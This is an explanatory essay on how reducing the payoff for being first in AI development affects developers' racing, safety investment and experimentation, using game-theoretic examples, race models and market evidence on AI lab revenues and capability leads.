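# How lowering the reward for being first changes AI developers' speed, experimentation and investment in safety

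## What the payoff from being first is

The first-mover payoff in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much more a developer gains by reaching a new capability before its rivals than by reaching it second or at the same time. A common worry in AI policy is that a large payoff leads developers to cut short safety testing and research, which take time. An obvious remedy is to shrink the payoff, because developers gain little by hurrying if second place is worth nearly as much as first. Economists have studied such races since the late 1970s, and it is far from clear from their work that this remedy always does what its supporters want.

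The prize is the total value at stake in a race, however the winner and losers divide it. For an AI developer, it may include sales, scarce researchers and chips, and influence over technical standards. Safety investment is the time, computing power or money that a developer spends to lower the chance of harm, and it slows development somewhat.

### One prize, divided two ways

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can either be careful and finish its safety testing or be fast and skip part of it. If both make the same choice, they tie and get 50 each. If only one is fast, it comes first and gets the larger share. Each fast developer adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows each developer's expected payoff, which is its share multiplied by the chance of no disaster. The numbers are invented to keep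 the arithmetic easy.

| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of disaster | Payoffs to A and B, first gets 90 and second 10 | Payoffs to A and B, first gets 60 and second 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 20% | 72 and 8 | 48 and 32 |
| Careful | Fast | 20% | 8 and 72 | 32 and 48 |
| Fast | Fast | 40% | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

Under the 90/10 division, if B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 72 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 8 by being careful and 30 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 30 each. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both were careful, each would get 50, but that is not an equilibrium because either one could get 72 by switching alone.

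The result is also a race to the bottom, in which all developers move early or unsafely although all would do better if none did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes the same pattern among AI companies, which end up with less safety than they would like and in roughly the positions they started from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Remarks on a conference stage are weak evidence of what either company would do, but both men ranked everybody going slow above everybody going fast, as in the table. The difficulty Amodei described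 corresponds to the temptation to go fast while others go slow, which pays 72.

Under the 60/40 division, A gets 50 from being careful and 48 from being fast if B is careful, or 32 and 30 if B is fast. A does better by being careful in both cases, and the only Nash equilibrium is now for both developers to be careful. The prize is still 100 and speed is as dangerous as before. Only the first-mover payoff has changed, from 80 to 20 measured against arriving second, and from 40 to 10 measured against arriving level.

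A cut that left the winner's share above 62.5 would not have slowed either developer. Moving from 90/10 to 70/30, for example, halves the gap between first and second, but both developers still go fast. The change at 62.5 is abrupt because the example allows only two choices. Developers who could test a little more or a little less would probably respond more gradually.

The example also assumes that the fast developer always takes the larger share, but real customers can switch to a better product that comes out later. Contest sensitivity is how strongly a head start raises a developer's odds of winning the larger share. If the division stays 90/10 but a lone fast developer wins only 65 times in 100, its expected share falls to 62. After the 20 percent risk of disaster, it can expect 49.6, slightly less than the 50 it would get by staying careful. Lowering contest sensitivity can therefore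 discourage rushing, as dividing the prize more evenly can.

The disaster in the table is a shared hazard, meaning a risk that falls on every developer, whoever causes it. Fudenberg and Koh model an extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits and the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone. A recall or lawsuit that hits only the careless company is not a shared hazard, because that company bears the loss itself.

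### Prize, timing and danger

The payoff from being first is different from the size of the prize. Doubling the prize in the table to 200 doubles every payoff but changes neither developer's choice. We therefore can't tell how hard developers will race from a forecast that AI will be worth trillions alone. A larger prize can even make developers more careful. If full testing also cost a fixed 10, both developers would go fast under the 60/40 division with a prize of 100, but both would be careful once the prize passed 500, because a disaster would destroy more while testing would cost the same.

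A developer may also hurry because income this year is worth more than income next year, which would be true even if it had no rivals. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) distinguishes this "profit incentive" from the "competitive threat" in a patent race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction with a thought experiment in which every lab arrives a month earlier. Each lab gets its income sooner, but no lab's odds of winning change.

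Finally, the hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's own speed that falls on others. In the 60/40 column, when A alone switches from careful to fast, B's payoff drops from 50 to 32. Ten of those 18 points are a transfer to A, which now gets the first share of 60 while B gets the second share of 40. This transfer is A's first-mover payoff, the amount it gains by arriving first instead of level with B. The other eight points are the hazard externality, which comes from B's 20 percent chance of losing its 40 in a disaster that A's haste made possible. The table leaves out people outside the industry, who may bear much more. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the everyday example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers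 as well as the cars' buyers.

Keeping these apart matters because a race to the bottom can happen even with no first-mover payoff. Suppose the prize is split evenly, 50 to each developer regardless of who finishes first, but a fast developer values its share 40 percent more because it comes sooner. If B is careful, A gets 56 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 42 by going fast and 40 by being careful. Both therefore go fast and get 42 each, although each would get 50 if both were careful. A single owner of both companies would compare a total of 84 from going fast with 100 from being careful, and would stay careful. Because the prize is already split evenly, dividing it differently cannot solve this problem.

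Forty percent is a lot to gain from timing. At the discount rate Gan uses, 3 percent a year, a lab would need a head start of about eleven years to gain that much. In Gan's illustrative calibration with three labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the danger falls by roughly 8.3 percent that month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that requirement, the hazard externality for 0.5 and discounting for 0.25. This breakdown is suggestive, but Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The 7.5 is therefore the remainder needed to produce that speed, not a measurement of any company.

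### From patent races to AI

The idea comes from the economics of patents. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, counts two models among the earliest and most influential treatments of research as a game between firms, those of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. In the set-up that Vickers gives for both, each of *n* firms chooses once, at the start, how much effort *x* to put into research. More effort raises the chance of success at every moment, luck settles the exact date, and the first firm to succeed receives profits worth *V* while the others receive nothing. Firm *i* expects

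*xᵢV* / (*r* + *x₁* + … + *xₙ*) − *c*(*xᵢ*),

where *r* is the discount rate and *c* is the cost of effort. The other firms' effort appears in the denominator, so whatever one firm does to speed up lowers what the rest can expect. No firm counts that loss, and Loury found that each therefore does more research than would be best for the firms together. Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise concluded that competition may bring "excessively fast research".

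Effort rises with *V* in this model. Because losers get nothing, *V* is both the prize and the payoff from being first, so the model cannot separate firms that hurry because the prize is large from firms that hurry because the winner takes all of it. Later economists separated these two effects. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) let the losing firm benefit from the winner's discovery and found that the usual results need no longer apply. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) gave the winner and loser separate rewards and found that narrowing the gap between them can move firms from doing too much research to doing too little.

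*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea of a race to AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful system, and each is tempted to neglect safety in order to finish first. In 2019, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to companies. They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer more safety but loses by providing it alone. These AI races differ from patent races in two ways. Haste can cause accidents as well as wasteful research, and developers choose how to divide their effort between speed and safety, whereas Loury's firms choose only how much research to do. When the reward for speed falls, a developer may put the freed effort into safety or may just do less.

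### The argument and the levers

The case for lowering the first-mover payoff in AI rests on four premises:

1. Safety costs speed.
2. Developers accept less safety because arriving first pays them much more than arriving second.
3. When arriving first pays less, the effort that developers take out of speed leaves more safety, and does not merely shrink useful work.
4. Policy can lower the first-mover payoff for every developer that matters to the outcome.

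If all four hold, a smaller first-mover payoff makes AI development safer. Each of them could fail while the others stood.

The assumption that safety work slows development seems the easiest to accept. Askell and colleagues note that testing, data curation and research into social effects take time and money. In Gan's model, a chip that runs safety research cannot train a stronger AI system at the same time. Developers may recover part of what they spend on safety, because customers who can judge safety will pay for it, and courts and regulators punish some failures. Askell and colleagues doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI, where buyers know little about how a system might fail.

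It is less certain that the first-mover payoff is what drives developers to cut corners. The hazard externality and impatience also push them to do so, as the case of the evenly divided prize showed. The payoff may also be small. Askell and colleagues concede that a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulation, and that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

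Whether slowing developers down improves safety depends on what their haste was producing. Part of that is experimentation, which means learning whether a system is safe by releasing it and watching what happens. The alternative is beta testing, which checks safety before release but may miss faults. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can cause premature release when first-mover advantages are strong, but can also lead firms to hold back so they can learn from a rival's experiment without running their own. A policy that improves the payoff from coming second could therefore reduce premature release but leave too few firms willing to go first.

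The three main policy tools are regulation, open release and shared standards. Regulation can limit the speed of every developer or require them all to meet a safety duty, so that none gains a lead by skipping a test. Open release means publishing model weights (the numbers that a trained system runs on) or research findings so that rivals can use them. This lets the second developer catch up quickly and raises the value of second place. Shared standards are tests and thresholds that developers agree to meet before they release a system, so that a company that waits for its results falls less far behind the others.

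Any of these may help with pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, but a safety measure can also leave the first-mover payoff unchanged. Gan makes this objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Another difficulty is that a rule or standard that binds only some developers leaves the rest free to collect the winner's share. Published findings also help foreign rivals as readily as domestic ones.

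## What being first is worth in the AI market

The second premise, that developers give up safety because coming first pays so much better, depends largely on how long an early advantage lasts. As an invented example, suppose two developers share a market worth 10 a month, and the one with the better model earns 6 while the other earns 4. If the rival catches up after seven weeks, the leader has earned about 3.2 more. If early customers stay for five years whatever the rival releases, the leader earns 120 more. An extra month of safety testing would therefore cost a developer a month in the lead, worth 2, if leads are short, but could cost it most of the 120 if early customers stay.

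A developer can lead in product quality, market share or research speed. Public evidence is good on product quality, patchier on market share and very limited on research speed.

### Why an early lead might last

One proposed source of a lasting lead is user data. Users of a released model submit requests, correct its mistakes and reveal which answers they prefer. The developer trains on this data to improve the model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Choi and colleagues note that the effect should matter most for rare requests, which are hard to foresee before release. They also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the loop is weaker when the data are not exclusive or learning soon levels off. If a model learns most of what it can from its first million conversations, a company with two million users is not far behind one with a hundred million. Choi and colleagues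 assume a first-mover advantage but do not estimate its size.

Switching costs may also make being first valuable. A person who moves to a rival's assistant may lose settings built around their habits, and a company that changes AI agents may have to reconnect its files and software and retrain staff. But these costs only help a developer keep existing customers, and in a fast-growing market much of next year's revenue comes from new spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025.

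Askell and colleagues point out that an early company may also secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Contracts of this size can keep capacity from rivals, but Anthropic must pay even if demand is lower than expected. Choi and colleagues add that the rising cost of the best models reduces the number of developers the market can support. That favors rich companies, whether or not they were early.

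### Time at the top of the capability index

The research organization Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to Epoch's July 2026 count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

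Companies overtake one another less often than that count suggests. A later table from Epoch AI also contains 17 changes of leading model up to June 2026, but in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model. In the other nine, the lead passed among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and June 2026, OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time, and no rival held first place for longer than twelve weeks. This looks more like a lasting advantage, but it may have little to do with having been first, because money, chips and good researchers would have helped OpenAI even if it had released GPT-4 second.

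Many of the leads were also too small to measure reliably. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the 90 percent confidence interval around each score is more than six points wide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's July table, but behind it in the later one. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a list of one researcher's findings. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is roughly seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra.

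The index therefore suggests that a lead in the quality of released models usually lasts weeks or a few months. It does not cover unreleased models, and a high score does not guarantee sales.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI started the current boom with ChatGPT in 2022, and its revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reported, and stayed ahead in the third. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

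| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis of the OpenAI figure | Basis of the Anthropic figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 4.6 | Press report | Leaked prospectus |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 4.8 | Press report | First half in the prospectus, less the second quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.5 | Press report | Press report |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 16.8 | Press report | Press report of results given to investors |
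| Run rate | Almost 50 (September) | 65 (July) | Investor documents | Unnamed sources |
| Expected run rate at the end of 2026 | – | 100 | – | Unnamed sources |

The most reliable figure is Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. It comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. OpenAI has published no accounts. Its quarterly figures come from the news site The Information, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (November 2026).

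Run rates deserve more caution. In late September several outlets put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. The Financial Times then found that documents sent to investors showed a figure of almost $50 billion, according to Ghosh in *OpenAI's revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had taken an August estimate of $40 billion and added the 70 percent growth OpenAI later reported. Anthropic's $65 billion is more plausible, because its third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year. The forecast of $100 billion looks doubtful, because by October investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

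The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share, according to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. This probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lead. About 48 percent of its revenue from January to September, or some $16 billion, came through cloud partners. The partners would have to keep roughly two-thirds of that for the lead over those nine months to disappear.

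Anthropic's rise is strong evidence that opening a market does not guarantee keeping it. It is weaker evidence that customers switch developers, because OpenAI's quarterly revenue also grew during 2026, from $5.7 billion to $10 billion, and Anthropic could have overtaken it by winning only new spending. Most of the growth came from coding agents, and Anthropic had launched its own, Claude Code, in early 2025. Anthropic was late to chatbots but not obviously late to coding agents, so some of its success may be a reward for moving first.

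OpenAI's early start seems to have given it a more lasting advantage in chatbots. Mint notes that no imitator has beaten ChatGPT in popularity. In a survey published in April 2026, Epoch found that use of Claude had risen by more than 40 percent but was still far below use of ChatGPT. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, argues that the volume of text a company's models process is a better guide to the long run than revenue, and that OpenAI's share of that volume is growing. He has a financial interest in that measure, but revenue could well understate the strength of a company that is winning users with low prices.

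### Switching and falling prices

Much of the evidence on switching comes from companies that sell software, and it is mixed. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, so its customers can evidently move a lot of work within months. Yet Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, so the work that moved was probably the less expensive work. Mint reports that many heavy users inside large companies have begun to switch to cheaper models. OpenAI doubled its revenue from business customers in the third quarter, partly by undercutting Anthropic's prices.

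Other customers appear to be more tied to their supplier. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives and concluded that 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. An overnight loss of service is much harder to cope with than a planned move to a rival. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, which reports the poll, also quotes a software executive on a real interruption. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. The executive said teams that had planned for losing a vendor barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble.

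Falling prices also limit what a developer can earn from an early lead. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Epoch AI compared models at a fixed level of capability and found that in 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer's own graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. It also found that larger open models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI concludes that a company can hardly keep a market advantage unless it builds better models or offers better services around them.

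Anthropic's accounts fit that conclusion. In the latest quarter covered by its prospectus, more than 80 percent of its revenue came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue surely came from existing customers who moved to the newest version of Claude and might otherwise have kept paying for the old one. Even so, a developer in this position must win a small advantage again and again. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and there may be no finish line. They argue that companies in such a race still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

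Short leads therefore weaken the second premise without refuting it. A developer that spends an extra month on testing probably loses some of that month's sales but keeps its place in the market. The lost sales could still be large. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, so losing a tenth of one month's revenue would cost it about $560 million. Companies sometimes accept such losses. OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after finding that the model fell short of its safety standards, although it was behind Anthropic in revenue at the time.

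### Research speed and strategic leads

A lead could matter far more if AI models speed up work on their successors. A developer with a better internal model can write code and run experiments faster, so it finishes the next model sooner, then uses that model to work even faster. Choi and colleagues take this argument from Korinek and Vipra, who think this cycle could lead to market dominance. As an early sign, they cite Google's 2024 statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code.

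The strength of this loop depends on how much faster research becomes. Suppose a developer has such a tool two months before its rival does. If the tool makes research 10 percent faster, the developer does 2.2 months of work and extends its lead by about six days. If the tool doubles the speed of research, the developer does four months of work and its lead grows to four months. A modest loop is therefore consistent with the frequent changes of leader on Epoch's index, but a strong one would make even a short lead very valuable.

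Anthropic appears to expect a strong loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets self-improving AI as the company's core business plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus is meant to attract investors as well as warn them, so it is not independent evidence that the plan will work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet improve itself. The filing suggests that Anthropic feels the pressure described in the second premise. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic concedes in the filing that its precautions may let less careful rivals improve their models faster.

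Neither revenue nor the index measures research speed directly. If a strong feedback loop were already operating, the leader's margin should be widening, and the two-point gap in September 2026 gives no sign of that. But developers may use models internally for months before releasing them, and the index would miss a lead in unreleased models.

For governments, the largest possible benefit of being first is a decisive strategic lead, one so great that a country could use it to keep its rivals from catching up. Askell and colleagues describe the equivalent for companies, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If progress became extremely rapid, a company slightly ahead in time would be far ahead in ability, and it could use that lead to undermine its competitors. Askell and colleagues consider the case for such rapid progress speculative.

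The record between the United States and China is different from the record between companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The American lead has lasted, but being ahead does not seem to have helped the United States pull further ahead. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the index. OpenAI had first passed that level in March, a little over four months earlier, so the gap was near the bottom of its usual range. A government that expects AI research to accelerate sharply could still think those four months are worth a great deal, and test scores from a period of steadier progress can't show that it is wrong.

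## A single race: the gap between winning and losing

How much safety a developer gives up depends on the size of its lead and on what it would lose by coming second. *Racing to the precipice*, the 2013 model of a race to build the first very powerful AI system, relates the two in one formula. The race in the model happens once and has one winner, so it fits the decisive strategic lead that worries governments better than it fits the market for AI models, where first place often changes hands within months.

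### The model

Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, which stands for how fast it could develop the system if it took no precautions. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. Only the winner's safety level affects the probability of disaster, which is 1 − *s*.

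A team that wins with a safe system gets 1, and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity is thus the first-mover payoff as a fraction of what the winner gets. Dividing a prize 90/10 gives an enmity of 0.89, because the loser gets a ninth of the winner's share, and dividing it 60/40 gives 0.33. Enmity can also be political, since a government may dread a rival's success for reasons that have little to do with money.

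Since the score is capability minus safety, a lead corresponds to an amount of safety. With a lead of 0.2, the runner-up could catch up by giving up a fifth of the full range of precautions. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 equals two months.

### How the runner-up limits the leader's safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses a safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. By staying behind, the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has nothing to gain from undercutting the leader as long as

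*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader picks the highest level that meets this condition:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

When this level is below 1, the runner-up chooses (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie but would lose if it added any more safety. In other Nash equilibria the leader is less safe, but the runner-up is so reckless that it would regret winning.

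With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the middle row, the runner-up would have to cut its safety level to just below 0.2 to win, and it already gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, by losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. It would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get from losing, so the leader would lose the race by being that careful.

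The leader itself can gain from a smaller share of the prize, because it becomes much more likely to collect that share. With a prize of 100 and the same lead of 0.2, the 90/10 division produces a safety level of 0.225, so the leader expects about 20. The 60/40 division produces a safety level of 0.6, so the leader expects 36. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, build on this result to argue that companies would have reason to promise to give away part of any enormous AI profits.

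### When a smaller gap does nothing

Lowering enmity helps much less when the race is close. If the teams are level, Δ is 0 and the leader's safety is 0 for any positive enmity. To see why, suppose both teams choose the same safety level *s*. Each wins half the time and expects (1 − *e*/2)*s*. A team that lowers its safety very slightly wins for certain and gets almost the whole of *s*. Its rival can do the same, and the undercutting stops only when no safety remains. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.01 therefore makes no difference, because the pressure to undercut disappears only when enmity is zero.

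With a small lead of 0.05, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety only from 0.05 to 0.1, and complete safety requires an enmity of 0.05 or less. The leader's safety depends on enmity relative to the lead. A policy that helps the runner-up catch up may lower enmity by making second place more valuable, but it also shortens the lead. If it halves both, the leader's safety doesn't change.

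These results are stark partly because the higher score always wins. If luck also mattered, a tiny cut in safety would not turn a tie into a certain win.

Shrinking the whole prize also leaves safety unchanged, as in the opening example with two developers, provided that a disaster destroys only the prize. Bova and colleagues show that scaling the winner's and the loser's payoffs by the same factor has no effect because it multiplies both sides of the runner-up's comparison.

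The result changes if a disaster also does damage that does not depend on the prize. *Racing to the precipice* does not cover this case, so the extension derived here is new. Let winning safely be worth *V*, let losing to a safe winner be worth (1 − *e*)*V*, and let a disaster cost every team *D*. The runner-up has no reason to undercut if

(*s* − Δ)*V* − (1 − *s* + Δ)*D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)*V* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

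The term (1 − *s*)*D* appears on both sides and drops out. What remains is *seV* ≤ Δ(*V* + *D*), so the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ(1 + *D*/*V*)/*e*).

Rescaling the payoffs confirms this. Adding *D* to every payoff and dividing by *V* + *D* makes winning worth 1 and a disaster 0, as in the original model, and makes the enmity *eV*/(*V* + *D*). Substituting this value into the original formula gives the same answer. When *D* is zero, the extension reduces to the original model.

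With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and a disaster that costs 100, the leader's safety is 0.4 if winning is worth 100. It falls to 0.3 if winning is worth 200, and rises to 0.6 if winning is worth 50 and to 1 if winning is worth 25. A smaller prize thus raises safety even when it is divided in the same way. As noted earlier, a fixed cost of testing has the opposite effect. Whether a boom in AI profits encourages or discourages care therefore depends partly on whether the fixed cost of a disaster or of testing is larger. Neither a smaller prize nor a costlier disaster makes exactly level teams safer, because their lead is zero, and zero multiplied by any finite number is zero.

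### What developers know about one another

Teams may not know how close the race is. *Racing to the precipice* compares three cases. If no team knows any capability, even its own, two teams both choose a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*), up to the same maximum. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/*e*. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

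| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1% |

In the model, a race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* suggested that this came close to describing AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It seems a poor description of companies that can now compare their released models on a public index.

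In the middle column, cutting enmity from 1 to almost nothing only halves the chance of disaster, so reducing the first-mover payoff leaves much of the danger in place. As enmity falls, each team's safety level gets closer to its capability, so the scores bunch together. A team can then overtake many possible rivals with a small cut in safety, which offsets the smaller reward for overtaking them. The remaining danger is lower when capabilities vary more widely, because fewer winners are then weak teams with little safety.

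Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. If *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know their rivals'. Under secrecy, only weak teams skimp on safety, and they seldom win, but teams that know each other's capabilities skimp whenever the race is close, even if both are strong. At an enmity of 0.2, openness is safer, with a 10 percent chance of disaster compared with 12 percent under secrecy. A smaller first-mover payoff can therefore make it safer for rivals to disclose their progress.

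*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. Greater contest sensitivity, meaning that a lead in score counts for more, usually makes the race more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they are close. Unless contest sensitivity is high, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The earlier warning against openness therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race.

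The atomic bomb project shows how fear of an unseen rival can drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a remark by Albert Einstein, published in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The remark is weak evidence that better information would have stopped the project, since the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

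Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause harm. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety turns into a public good. Each state's precautions slow only that state but protect both.

Even a long lead may not be safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2021) find that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that model, a wider gap raises the danger when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. The finding about enmity also gives governments a reason to reduce it even when one side is far ahead.

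### When the shared hazard cancels out

*Racing to the precipice* does not let any team stay out of the race. In the earlier example with a prize and a disaster cost of 100 each, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader expects to lose 20 and the runner-up expects to lose 60. Both would prefer that nobody built the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that rational players could build it anyway, however bad the disaster might be.

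In Tan's model, two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive tasks. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, and the player that did not deploy gets a share *S* of that value. Otherwise, a disaster costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

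The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose *V* is 50, π is 0.8, *I* is 8, *D* is 200 and the follower gets nothing from a safe system. The leader expects 40 − 40 − 8, or −8, while the follower expects −40, so each player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy. If *D* doubles to 400, the payoffs become −48 and −80, but leading is still better by 32. In both cases, a player prefers leading to following once *V* passes 10, but leading breaks even only when *V* reaches 60 in the first case and 110 in the second. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds (10 to 60, then 10 to 110) the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

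Tan's printed condition for this region to exist contains an algebra error. The two thresholds imply that the region exists whenever *D* is greater than *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)). If the winner takes everything, any positive *D* is enough, so the correction does not weaken Tan's main case. Tan places the current contest between the United States and China inside the region on a chart, but as an illustration, not an estimate.

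Tan's model strongly supports sharing the prize. In the example, raising the follower's share to 40 percent makes leading and following equally attractive. An equal split removes the wish to lead at any value of *V*, but the follower then gets half the value without paying to deploy, so both players might wait for the other even when the system is safe and valuable.

The cancellation requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. Tan relaxes this assumption for players who think they are safer than their rivals. If the rival's system has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, the player loses 60 instead of 40 by following, and a larger *D* makes the player keener to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and notes that AI executives have justified their haste in this way.

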